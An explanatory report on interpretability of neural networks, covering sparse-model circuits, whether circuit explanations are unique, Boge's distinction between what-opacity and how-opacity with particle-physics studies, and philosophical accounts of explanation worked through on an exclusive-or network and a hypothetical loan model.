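2. Another unit in the same layer has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
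3. Later, an attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text.
4. The copied value determines which mark the model produces.

This is a complete pathway from input to output, and every connection in it has a role. Its main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them, so the pathway is not completely isolated.

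Python lists can contain other lists, so another circuit determines whether to close one list or two. It calculates the average number of opening brackets per token and compares the result with a threshold. If the threshold were 0.15, for example, the model would correctly classify a simple list with one opening bracket in ten tokens (0.1) and a nested list with two in ten (0.2). But a nested list with two opening brackets in 50 tokens averages only 0.04, so the model should misclassify it as simple.

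Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict this kind of mistake, and the full sparse model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. The correct prediction is stronger evidence than a circuit's success on the examples used to find it, because it was about inputs the researchers had not yet tried.

The researchers chose these two tasks and a third because they looked simple, and each circuit took about a day's work. The third circuit was only partly clear. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger model can improve both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect to build a leading model this way.

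Researchers have also tried to use sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with learned "bridges" that translate between their internal states. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to carry the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second test had a weaker effect. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that some circuits in sparse models have counterparts in dense ones.

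In follow-up work, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these sparse models one at a time, which is not true of dense models. If the bank had trained a sparse network, the engineer would have a better chance of saying what the connection with a weight of −0.82 does, though she still might not know why training gave it that value.

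### When several circuits pass the same test

Two researchers might find different circuits that reproduce a model's behaviour equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit.

The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes "exclusive or", meaning that the output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can do this in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", and to output 1 if either is true. Both methods always give the right answer, but they use different intermediate steps.

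Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that gave all the right answers with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a simple logical step, such as "and" or "or", and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible methods and looking for each one in the network. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the method, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 matches with perfect scores, including some for each method, so by this test the same network carried out both.

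Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations the first approach found rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one.

The totals probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree, because the team counted every circuit that passed, including larger ones with unnecessary parts. Many of the 85 may therefore overlap. But Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity criteria, such as choosing the smallest circuit, could not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

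They discuss the less strict view that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists, for instance, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This view is reasonable for an engineer who only wants to repair a model, but less satisfying for the nurse, who wants to know which calculation led to her refusal. Someone who wants a single answer could demand stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including parts it would otherwise leave out.

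The problem may mainly affect tiny networks with spare capacity. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four tasks. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a test on language models from three families, in which researchers tried every subset of the units that a typical analysis would report. Alternatives were common for low-confidence answers and less common for high-confidence ones.

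The most promising reply is that different circuits may describe the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by producing "D" after "A B C D … A B C". Some circuits were found using common words and others using rare words. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by the circuits for most word groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

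Even repeated searches with the same kind of words produced different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues think this happens because several connections in a network can do the same job, and the search keeps only some of them. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small networks to use two separate rules, and the tests distinguished them.

They also found a problem with the usual way of testing circuits. If a circuit includes one of the 50 connections that leave a unit, for example, many researchers keep all 50 during the test, so 49 connections outside the explanation contribute to the result. In this experiment, that practice raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. Some published circuits may therefore explain less than their scores suggest.

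*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also starts from the finding that explanations need not be unique, but it reports that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable and that this kind of evidence did not hold up under reasonable changes to the analysis. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were, which may be why their circuits agreed so well. Researchers probably have to test case by case whether two circuits amount to the same explanation.

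A network may actually use more than one route. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* cites work by Wang and colleagues, who found backup components in a language model that took over when researchers disabled the main ones. Suppose the bank's network has one circuit that lowers the nurse's score because of her postcode and another that takes over when the first is disabled. If the refusal stands after the engineer switches off the first circuit, the engineer might conclude that the postcode didn't matter, even though it led to the original refusal.

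## What has a trained model learned, and why is that a separate question?

An engineer who has found the circuit that led to the nurse's refusal still needs to know what the circuit responds to in the loan records. The bank supplied ten columns, but the network may rely on a combination that nobody entered, such as late payments relative to the age of the account, and the combination may have no name. Not knowing what the circuit responds to is what-opacity. Boge thinks it matters more to science than how-opacity, because the features behind a successful prediction may be clues to what produced the data.

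His main examples come from particle physics, where researchers can compare what a network has learned with quantities they already understand.

### Features that nobody supplied

Physicists search for new particles by smashing protons together. The heavy particles they look for usually decay before they reach a detector, so physicists measure the lighter particles that remain and work backwards. A useful quantity for this is the invariant mass, m, of the particle that decayed:

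m² = E² − p²

Here E is the total energy of the remaining particles and p is the size of their total momentum, in units where the speed of light is 1. Suppose a detector records two very light particles, each with an energy of 500 GeV (a unit of both energy and mass). If they flew off in opposite directions, their momenta cancelled and the original particle had a mass of 1,000 GeV. If they flew in the same direction, their momenta added up to 1,000 GeV and the mass was close to zero. The energies are the same in both cases, so a model can only distinguish them by combining several measurements nonlinearly.

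Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014), in *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*, tested whether a network needed these derived quantities. The task was to distinguish simulated collisions that produced hypothetical heavy Higgs bosons from those that produced pairs of top quarks and left behind the same kinds of particles. Each method received 21 basic measurements, seven invariant masses calculated from them, or all 28. The table gives the chance that a method ranked a random Higgs collision above a random top-quark collision, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

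| Method | 21 basic measurements | 7 derived masses | All 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees (many small trees added together) | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
| Deep network | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |

The shallower methods in the table did better with the physicists' masses than with the basic measurements. The deep network had the highest score of any method on the basic measurements, and adding the masses raised its score by only 0.005. Extra units did not make up for the lack of depth, since a network with 10,000 units in a single hidden layer reached only 0.790 on the basic measurements.

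Baldi and colleagues conclude that deep networks automatically discover the insight contained in the derived masses. The scores support a slightly weaker claim, that the deep network extracted whatever useful information the masses contain, which it could have done without calculating any mass. The team also trained networks to calculate the seven masses, and a shallow network was only a little less accurate than a deep one. So a network's ability to calculate a quantity is poor evidence that it uses that quantity to classify collisions.

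The more puzzling result is that the deep network scored only 0.800 when it was given the seven masses alone. The basic measurements must therefore contain useful information that the masses leave out. To investigate, Baldi and colleagues looked at which collisions each network selected when it rejected 90% of the top-quark collisions. A shallow network given the seven masses mostly picked collisions whose masses were close to the values expected for the Higgs particles. The deep network picked those too, but it also kept Higgs collisions with less typical masses. This is a fairly pure example of what-opacity, because the comparison shows which extra collisions the network could recognise but not which features it used.

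The gap was much smaller in a search for supersymmetric particles. A shallow network scored 0.867 on the basic measurements, and the best deep network scored 0.876. Adding derived quantities raised these scores to 0.875 and 0.879. Baldi and colleagues suggest that physicists would gain little by inventing more derived quantities for this task, so researchers can learn something about the data from a network's score even when the network is opaque.

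Boge's second example comes from biology. In 2020, Senior and colleagues described a network that predicted the distances between amino acids in a folded protein. They used integrated gradients to find which parts of the input affected each prediction. This method starts from a neutral input, gradually changes it into the real one and adds up the effect of each feature along the way.

The small loan network from earlier in the report illustrates this. The applicant with an income of 0.5 and debts of 0.6 scores 0.51, while someone with the same income and no debts scores 1.00. As debts rise from 0 to 0.5, each unit of debt lowers the score by 0.75. From 0.5 to 0.6, each unit of debt lowers it by 1.15, because the second hidden unit is now active. The total effect of debts is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1.15 = 0.49, which is exactly the difference between the two scores.

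Senior and colleagues examined a network's predictions for pairs of amino acids that touch in the folded protein. The most influential inputs all came from the secondary structures (local shapes such as helices) that one or both amino acids belonged to, although nobody had marked these structures in the input. The researchers concluded that the network makes intermediate predictions and uses them to find important interactions. The maps of influential inputs fit that conclusion, but they don't show whether anything in the network represents a helix. The researchers could recognise the pattern only because earlier experiments had established the proteins' structures.

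### Removing information from the data

Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, used a more direct test in which they removed the information about one quantity from the data, trained new networks and measured how much performance dropped. They call the method planing, after the woodworking technique, because it flattens the distribution of the chosen quantity.

Suppose 200 simulated collisions fall into one range of masses and 50 into another. Each collision in the first range counts 1/200 during training, and each in the second counts 1/50, so both ranges have the same total weight. Chang and colleagues weighted both the collisions they were looking for and the background this way. Every mass was then equally common in both groups, so mass no longer helped to tell them apart.

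The first test used artificial points in three-dimensional space. The points to be found were more common inside a circle, and their frequency changed steadily with height, while the background points were spread evenly. The second test used simulated decays of a hypothetical particle with a mass of 1,000 GeV into an electron and its antiparticle, a positron. The networks had to distinguish these decays from ordinary ones that involve a photon. The linear network had no hidden layers, and the deep network had three.

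| Task | Information removed | Linear network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in space | None | 0.613 | 0.812 |
| Points in space | Distance from the centre of the circle | 0.610 | 0.610 |
| Points in space | Distance and height | 0.508 | 0.500 |
| New particle | None | 0.746 | 0.989 |
| New particle | Invariant mass | 0.506 | 0.494 |

With the mass removed, both networks could only guess, so the mass must have been the only useful information about the new particle. Chang and colleagues also ran an experiment like Baldi's, in which they left the data alone and gave the linear network the mass as an extra input. It scored 0.939, still well below the deep network's 0.989, probably because the new particle appears as a peak in the middle of the range of masses and a linear network can only separate high masses from low ones. From this result alone, a physicist might have wrongly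 concluded that the deep network had found something besides the mass. Baldi and colleagues avoided this problem by also testing the deep network on the masses alone.

In a second version of the simulation, the new particle interacted only with "left-handed" particles, which affects the directions in which the electron and positron fly off. Removing the mass left the linear network with a score of 0.627, so the data still contained something useful. Chang and colleagues noticed that, in the flattened data, the electron usually had a larger rapidity, a measure of motion along the beam, than the positron. The difference between the sizes of the two rapidities had a correlation of 0.90 with the linear network's output. When they removed this difference along with the mass, the scores fell to 0.524 for the linear network and 0.532 for the deep one. The small remainder may come from the way they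 divided the data into ranges.

This is a good method for finding out what the data contain, but it doesn't examine the original network. Chang and colleagues train a new network on each altered dataset and assume that a deep enough network uses all the information available. Suppose the bank's records include a column for the applicant's branch, and each postcode has its own branch. Removing the information about postcodes would also make the branches useless, and vice versa. Performance would drop by the same amount in both tests, even if the bank's network used only the postcodes. The engineer would know that location mattered but not which column had lowered the nurse's score.

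### Boge's argument for independence

Boge argues that what-opacity is independent of how-opacity, so reducing one need not reduce the other. He counts two kinds of opacity as independent if researchers can address them with separate sets of variables that refer to different features of the process. Variables such as the weights or the activation function describe the learning method and are used to address how-opacity, while variables such as a particle's mass or a protein's structure describe the task and are used to address what-opacity.

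Boge admits that many studies address both how a network learns and what it learns. To show that the two questions can be separated, he needs one study that addresses only the "how" and another that addresses only the "what". He uses Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) for the "how" and Chang and colleagues for the "what".

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby followed networks through training by measuring how much information each layer contained about the input and about the correct label. Their measure is mutual information:

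I(X; T) = H(X) − H(X | T)

H(X) is the uncertainty about the input, X, and H(X | T) is the uncertainty that remains once the layer's state, T, is known. Their networks received 12 yes-or-no inputs, which gives 4,096 equally likely patterns, or 12 bits of uncertainty. If a layer's state only identifies which of 64 equally large groups the pattern belongs to, 64 patterns remain possible, which is 6 bits of uncertainty. The layer therefore contains 12 − 6 = 6 bits of information about the input.

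Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby repeated the experiment with 50 random sets of starting weights and reported two phases of training. In the first, the gradients consistently pointed towards a lower error, and the layers quickly gained information about the label. In the second, much longer phase, random variation in the gradients was larger than their average. The weights drifted almost at random, and the layers lost information about the input while keeping what they needed to predict the label. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this process compression and thought it largely explained why deep networks do well on new cases. They also inferred that a great many different networks perform almost equally well, and that interpreting a single weight is therefore "practically meaningless".

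Boge points out that the patterns could have stood for anything. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby tried other rules for labelling them and reached the same conclusions, so they were studying how networks learn and treated the data as fixed. Chang and colleagues changed the physical quantities in the data and did not examine how the weights changed during training.

Later researchers have disputed the second phase. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Saxe and colleagues found in 2018 that compression did not occur in networks using ReLU, the activation function that turns negative sums into zero. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that these networks still did well on new cases, so compression cannot be necessary for that. It proposes a different measure of information, under which compression appears with five activation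 functions. Boge knew of the criticism by Saxe and colleagues but says it does not affect his argument, because he only needs an example of research into how networks learn. He is right that even a mistaken answer can show that the question is a separate one.

But *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* also reports a 2019 finding by Gabrié and colleagues that compression can occur with ReLU if the data contain both relevant and irrelevant information. If so, how a network trains depends partly on what is in its data.

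The two studies also overlap more than Boge's criterion allows. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby defined their measurements in terms of the input and the label, and they varied the number of training examples. Chang and colleagues used a variable that belongs to the learning method when they compared networks with and without hidden layers to test whether the remaining information was linear. Boge could reply that the main results do not depend on these comparisons. For example, the deep network's drop from 0.989 to 0.494 is enough to identify the mass as the useful information, without a comparison to the linear network.

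### Separate questions with shared causes

Even if the two studies had nothing in common, the things they study could have the same cause. A doctor can measure a fever with a thermometer and examine a rash with a magnifying glass, but one infection may have caused both, and treating it would get rid of both. Boge's criterion shows that people can investigate what-opacity and how-opacity separately, but not that the two have separate causes.

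Saliency maps directly challenge the separation. A saliency map shows how much a small change in each input would change the output, and researchers calculate it from the trained weights. For the applicant with debts of 0.6, the map would consist of the effective weights from earlier, 1.4 for income and −1.15 for debts. Boge lists weights among the variables for how-opacity, yet here they help to show which features matter. He accepts in a note that reducing how-opacity first can sometimes help with what-opacity.

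He may concede too much, because the engineer can draw the map from the final weights without knowing how training produced them. She could draw the same map if someone had set those weights by hand. Saliency maps therefore show that knowing the weights can reduce what-opacity, but not that knowing how the model was trained can.

Stein and Raidl make the stronger claim that it does. The function a network computes is a direct product of its training, so they expect that research into the training will most likely help explain the predictions too. Some evidence supports this. Saxe and colleagues showed that deep linear networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first. If the bank's network behaves similarly and the engineer stops its training early, she can use this finding about training to predict that the network will rely on the strongest patterns in the loan records.

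This help has limits. Suppose a clerk deletes the column headings before the engineer trains the network. She could study the speed of training, look for phases and explain some of the final weights. She might find that the network relies heavily on column seven, but nothing about the training would show her that the column contains postcodes. Conversely, Chang and colleagues could identify the mass as the useful information without explaining how any network had learned to use it. We can answer either question without answering the other, which seems to be the best reason for keeping them separate.

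How much this matters depends partly on what "opacity" means. Beisbart says the word can be an umbrella term for all the difficulties people have with machine learning, or can be reserved for one specific problem that explains many of them. An umbrella term would unsurprisingly cover two difficulties. Boge's claim is more substantial if opacity is a single problem, but a shared cause would then be a stronger objection to it.

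### Are deep networks unique in this respect?

Boge also claims that what-opacity sets deep networks apart from all traditional scientific models, including computer simulations. Søgaard, who doubts that their opacity is unique, notes that people also attribute inference opacity to other methods, such as stacked ensembles, which feed the predictions of several models into another model. If what-opacity is unique to deep networks, it must differ from inference opacity, but Søgaard doesn't try to say how.

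The search for supersymmetric particles somewhat supports Søgaard's side. The boosted decision trees scored 0.850 on the basic measurements but only 0.835 on the quantities that physicists had derived from them, so the trees also found useful information that the derived quantities lacked. That information may have been in single measurements, though, rather than in some unnamed combination. On the Higgs task, some larger shallow networks did very slightly better with the basic measurements than with the derived masses, but only deep networks did much better. Depth seems to make a network much better at finding hidden features in some data, but there is little reason to think that only deep networks can find them.

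The contrast with simulations is more convincing. Scientists begin a simulation with some idea of the thing they want to simulate and write that idea into the code. Someone who trains a network needs ideas only about the inputs and outputs, and the features in between may correspond to nothing that anyone has thought of. This is a better reason for the contrast than the main one Boge gives, which is that a simulation's code contains all the information about why certain starting values lead to certain results. A network's weights also contain all the information about its results, and on Humphreys's definition, opacity depends on what people know, not on where the information is.

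### Recovering a concept from a network

Researchers have sometimes managed to identify what a network has learned. Boge and de Regt, in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, describe several examples:

- In 2017, Bau and colleagues studied a network that named whole scenes in photographs. They compared the parts of an image that strongly activated a unit with the objects that people had marked in it. Some units matched dogs, although nobody had trained the network to recognise dogs.
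- In 2018, Bau and colleagues found units that matched trees in a network that generated pictures. When they set more and more of these units to zero, more and more trees disappeared from the pictures.
- In 2020, Iten and colleagues forced a network to pass everything it needed through a layer of only a few units. When it learned to predict the motion of a simulated pendulum, those units came to represent the two constants in the pendulum's equation. When it learned to predict where the sun and planets appear from Earth, they came to represent angles measured around the sun.

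The test with the trees is the most convincing, because a unit can match an object without affecting the result. Bau and colleagues switched the units off and showed that the network used them to produce trees. Lindsey and colleagues found the same kind of evidence in 2025 when they replaced "Texas" with "California" inside a language model and its answer changed to "Sacramento".

In all these examples, the researchers already knew the concept and could recognise it. But networks can also use features that people do not notice. In a well-known case, a network correctly labelled a photograph of a panda. After researchers added a little noise that hardly changed how the picture looked, the network labelled it a gibbon, with more confidence. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues made a set of training images in which the only useful features were ones that a little noise would destroy. A network trained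 on these images still did very well on ordinary photographs, so the fragile features were real patterns in the data and not just mistakes by the network.

It would be much harder to recover a concept that nobody has. Chang and colleagues had to choose which quantity to remove, and they chose the invariant mass because physicists already knew it was important. Boge and de Regt doubt that anyone without the concept of invariant mass would notice what information was missing from the flattened data.

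The second simulated particle suggests a way to find out what a network has learned. Chang and colleagues removed what they understood, found that a network could still do better than guessing, and looked for a quantity that explained the remainder. They also propose automatically testing a large set of combinations to find the one whose removal hurts performance most. This could find a combination that physicists have never used, provided it is in the set, but someone would then have to work out what it means. Boge insists on this last step because he thinks that a network contains no model of the world until people interpret it, and that talk of its internal model is a metaphor.

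Boge also thinks that networks trained without labels have the greatest potential for discoveries that require new concepts, because labels tie a network to what scientists already believe. Champion replies in *Strong Novelty Regained* that labels based on old concepts need not prevent the discovery of new ones. For example, a network can learn to predict where aftershocks will follow an earthquake from labels that only record where past aftershocks occurred. These labels don't specify how main shocks and aftershocks are related, so studying the network might still change how scientists think about that relationship. Similarly, the bank's network could rely on a pattern that no economist has described, even though its labels are only "repaid" and "defaulted".

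If the engineer suspected that the pattern was late payments relative to account age, she could remove that information from the records and retrain the network to see whether it helps predict defaults. She could also look for the units that seem to represent the pattern in the original network, change their values and see whether the nurse's score moves. She needs this second test to explain the refusal, because the pattern could help predict defaults without having affected this network's decision.

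## Does calculating an output from the weights explain it?

The engineer can use the network's weights to work through every step of the calculation that turns the nurse's ten figures into a score of 0.31. Whether this calculation explains the refusal depends on what an explanation is. Philosophers of science disagree about that, and their accounts are easier to compare on a network small enough to understand completely.

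### A network that counts and corrects

Some staircase lights follow the exclusive-or rule, with a switch at each end and the light on when exactly one switch is up. A network needs only two hidden units to compute it:

h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0)

h₂ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0)

output = h₁ − 2 × h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 2 × 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 |
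| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 × 1 = 0 |

The first unit counts how many inputs are 1. This count is the right answer in the first three rows but is 2 too high in the last. The second unit corrects the error because it is active only in the last row, where its weight of −2 subtracts the extra 2. We can check this interpretation by holding h₂ at zero, which makes the outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2, the same as the count.

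### Explanation as derivation

Modern discussion of scientific explanation starts from the deductive-nomological model, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948. ("Nomological" means roughly "lawful".) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes an explanation in this model as a valid argument with true premises, whose conclusion states what is being explained. At least one premise must be a law of nature, and the argument must be invalid without it. For example, someone could explain Mars's position on a given night by deducing it from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their earlier positions and velocities.

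Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks fit this model as well as any natural phenomenon does. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density, a risk factor for cancer. The weights, and the rule that an image goes into the most probable category, take the place of laws. The numbers in one woman's image are the particular facts, and the image's category follows by deduction. Likewise, the exclusive-or network's formula is the general premise, "both inputs are 1" is the particular fact, and an output of 0 follows.

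Hempel later added the inductive-statistical model, in which statistical laws and other premises make an outcome highly probable but not certain. If penicillin cures most streptococcus infections and Jones took it for one, those facts explain why Jones recovered. Erasmus and colleagues use this model to explain why the mammogram network is accurate, rather than why it put a particular image in a particular category. They cite the training procedure and training images, which make it likely that the network will agree with expert radiologists. In testing, it agreed with them on 77% of images.

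The philosopher Andrés Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, objects that they do not say how details of training could amount to statistical laws. He also thinks the model does not help explain single outputs, because a law such as "this network nearly always recognises cats" only repeats that the network is reliable.

If the bank's network approves 90% of applicants who, like the nurse, have steady pay and unremarkable debts, that figure makes her refusal improbable, so it cannot explain the refusal in Hempel's sense. The finding that 40% of retrained networks refuse her could not explain it either. By contrast, Wesley Salmon's statistical-relevance model of 1971 explains an outcome, however improbable, by listing the factors that change its probability. Salmon accepted the odd consequence that the same factors would explain an approval equally well.

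### The same argument with 21,100 weights

The derivation of the nurse's score has the same form as the one for exclusive-or. Its premises are 21,100 weights, the biases and ten figures from her record, and its conclusion is 0.31. Erasmus and colleagues hold that the derivation's length does not affect whether it is an explanation. They call this the indefeasibility of explanation.

Erasmus and colleagues argue for it by substitution. Suppose a steel ball rolls across a table because someone holds a magnet near it. A short explanation uses the law that magnets attract ferrous metals. If we replace that law with several detailed ones that jointly imply it, the ball's movement still follows from laws and facts. The new argument is harder to follow but still meets the definition. They argue the same about explanations that cite causes or mechanisms, since a mechanism with many extra parts is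 still a mechanism.

Erasmus and colleagues accept that complexity affects understanding. On most recent accounts, understanding something requires both having an explanation and grasping it, and people differ in what they can grasp. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability is really between accuracy and ease of understanding. They argue that people need interpretation, defined as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

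One way to do this is to cover fewer cases. They describe a network that computes the absolute value of a number. For positive inputs, we can simply say that it returns its input. Similarly, if x₂ is always 0, the exclusive-or network returns x₁ and never applies the correction.

The argument from substitution works if there is already a short explanation. People understand why the ball moved before anyone adds the detailed laws, but the engineer has no short explanation of the nurse's score to expand. The exclusive-or derivation also included an interpretation of each unit. Without the words "count" and "correction", it would only prove that the output is 0. The derivation of the nurse's score has 300 intermediate values and no indication of what any of them is for, so it only proves what the score is.

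Hempel might have accepted the proof as an explanation. He thought an explanation gives us understanding by showing that the event was to be expected, and anyone who had done the multiplications would have expected an output of 0.31.

### Valid arguments that explain nothing

Räz thinks that fitting an argument to the deductive-nomological model proves little, because philosophers know of arguments that fit it but explain badly. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow. The pole's height and the laws of light explain the shadow's length. We can also use the same laws to deduce the height from the shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. Similarly, we can use the exclusive-or formula to deduce an input from the output. If the output is 1 and x₁ is 1, then x₂ must be 0, but the output does not explain the input.

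Other arguments fail as explanations because they contain something irrelevant. No man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones is a man who takes them, so John Jones does not become pregnant. The argument is valid and its premises may be true, but the pills are not the reason he does not become pregnant. Salmon concluded that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

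Erasmus and colleagues reply that irrelevant premises make an explanation worse without destroying it, and that the complexity of accurate networks is relevant. The second claim is doubtful. Even in the exclusive-or network, the threshold in the first unit has no effect, because x₁ + x₂ is never negative. Researchers could also hold most of a sparse language model fixed without stopping it from closing quotations.

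How much detail is relevant also depends on what is being explained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes Michael Strevens's procedure for finding the relevant details. The procedure starts with premises describing everything that influenced an event, then removes or weakens any that aren't needed to derive the event. When a rock breaks a window, many physical details affect how the glass shatters but not whether it does, so an explanation of why the window broke can leave them out.

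Strevens's account is about causes, but the same procedure works on the exclusive-or network. To explain why the output is exactly 0 when both inputs are 1, we need to say that the second unit's weight is exactly −2. To explain why that output is below a cut-off of 0.5, we only need to say that the weight is below −1.5.

The bank refused the nurse because her score was below a cut-off. The exact weights belong in a derivation of 0.31, but many of their decimal places probably don't help explain the refusal. On Strevens's view, then, we would get an explanation by removing from the full calculation whatever the refusal did not depend on. Nobody knows how much would remain. If thousands of premises were left, Erasmus and colleagues could fairly reply that all of them were relevant and that length alone is no objection.

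### Are weights laws?

Páez's more basic objection to the deductive-nomological version is that a network contains no laws. Hempel counted "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" as a law, but not "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald", which, even if true, only summarises facts about a few particular people. Páez argues that a list of weights is also just a collection of particular facts about one custom-made device.

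The individual weights are particular facts, but the function they define is more general. The bank's network gives a score for any ten numbers, including records that no applicant has ever had. Páez himself says elsewhere in the same chapter that a model's unlimited range of inputs and outputs makes it similar to a law of nature. But this generality comes from arithmetic. "Any network with these weights gives this record a score of 0.31" is true of every such network, and we can establish it by calculation without discovering a law of nature.

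This is a serious problem for the deductive-nomological model, but a smaller one for the claim that networks have explanations. Biologists explain inheritance with Mendel's law of segregation, which has exceptions, and some philosophers have concluded that explanations do not need laws at all.

Páez also argues that nobody can check whether a description of the hidden layers is true, because many different sets of weights would predict equally well. That would be a problem for someone who had only the training data and the predictions, but the engineer can read the weights in the bank's file. Páez is more convincing when he says that nobody can make sense of the connection between those numbers and the features of the input.

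### Looking for causes and mechanisms

Salmon later gave up trying to define explanation statistically and proposed the causal-mechanical model. In this model, we explain an event by tracing the causal processes and interactions that led to it. A causal process can carry a mark, as a baseball carries a scuff through the air. A shadow is not a causal process, because a change to its shape disappears unless someone keeps renewing it. An interaction occurs when two processes meet and change each other, as when two cars collide and both come away with dents.

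Erasmus and colleagues treat the operations of a network's layers as causal processes and the signals between units as interactions. Páez objects that this is only an analogy, since a number does not carry a mark through space. The computer's circuits do contain real causal processes, but the same calculation can use different physical components each time it runs, so it would be hard to connect any particular current with the operation of a hidden unit.

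Hardware causes still matter when the hardware malfunctions. If a flipped bit had changed the nurse's score from 0.71 to 0.31, no correct calculation from the stored weights would give 0.31, and the engineer would have to cite the physical fault to explain the score.

Philosophers known as the new mechanists explain a phenomenon by describing the parts of a system, what the parts do and how they are organised. An explanation of how a cell makes a protein, for example, describes how molecules bind to one another, move and release the finished chain. An exclusive-or network has just two hidden parts, one that counts and one that corrects. For the mammogram network, Erasmus and colleagues think the description can usually stop at units and layers, without going down to the circuitry.

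The new mechanists disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. Some think that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. In the original Hodgkin-Huxley model, a nerve cell sends a signal by opening and closing channels in its membrane, but the model does not specify how molecules open and close them. Carl Craver therefore calls it only a sketch of a mechanism. By his standard, a traced circuit in a language model would also be a sketch wherever it contains error nodes or leaves the attention shares unexplained.

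In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should look for mechanisms in networks, because current methods explain a system piecemeal and don't show how it works as a whole. They recommend strategies from the life sciences, such as dividing a system into functional parts, locating those parts and manipulating them in experiments.

Páez replies that new mechanists identify parts and activities by their physical properties, so a trained model has no genuine mechanism. This is partly a dispute about the word "mechanism". Researchers learned something about how the language model worked from the experiment that changed its output from "Austin" to "Sacramento", whether or not the model's features count as physical parts.

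### What would have been different?

Interventionist accounts do not require laws or a physical mechanism. In James Woodward's 2003 version, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E. An intervention is a manipulation that affects E only through C, as in a well-designed experiment. We explain E by stating a relationship between C and E from which we can work out how E would have differed if C had been different. If Jones, a man who takes birth control pills, stopped taking them, he still would not become pregnant, so the pills do not explain why he isn't pregnant.

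In the exclusive-or network with both inputs at 1, changing either input to 0 raises the output from 0 to 1. Holding the correction at zero instead raises the output to 2. Removing the threshold from the first unit does not change the output for any of the four input combinations, so the threshold does not help explain these outputs. These experiments show which parts matter, which the derivation alone did not.

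The choice of interventions matters. Suppose we add two more units to the network, each equal to x₁, with weights of 3 and −3 to the output. They cancel each other out, so all four outputs stay the same. With inputs of 1 and 0, removing only the first of these units lowers the output from 1 to −2, while removing both leaves it at 1. An engineer who tested units one at a time would think both added units were essential.

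Interventions can also distinguish networks whose recorded behaviour is identical. Another network for exclusive or compares the inputs instead of counting them:

output = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + max(x₂ − x₁, 0)

The second network gives the same results as the first on all four pairs of inputs. If both inputs are 0.5, however, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Woodward considers the range of changes over which a relationship holds. Hooke's law, for example, correctly gives the force of a spring until someone stretches the spring too far. "The output is 1 when the inputs differ" is true of both networks for inputs of 0 and 1, but it fails for the first network with inputs such as 0.2 and 0.3, for which the output is 0.5.

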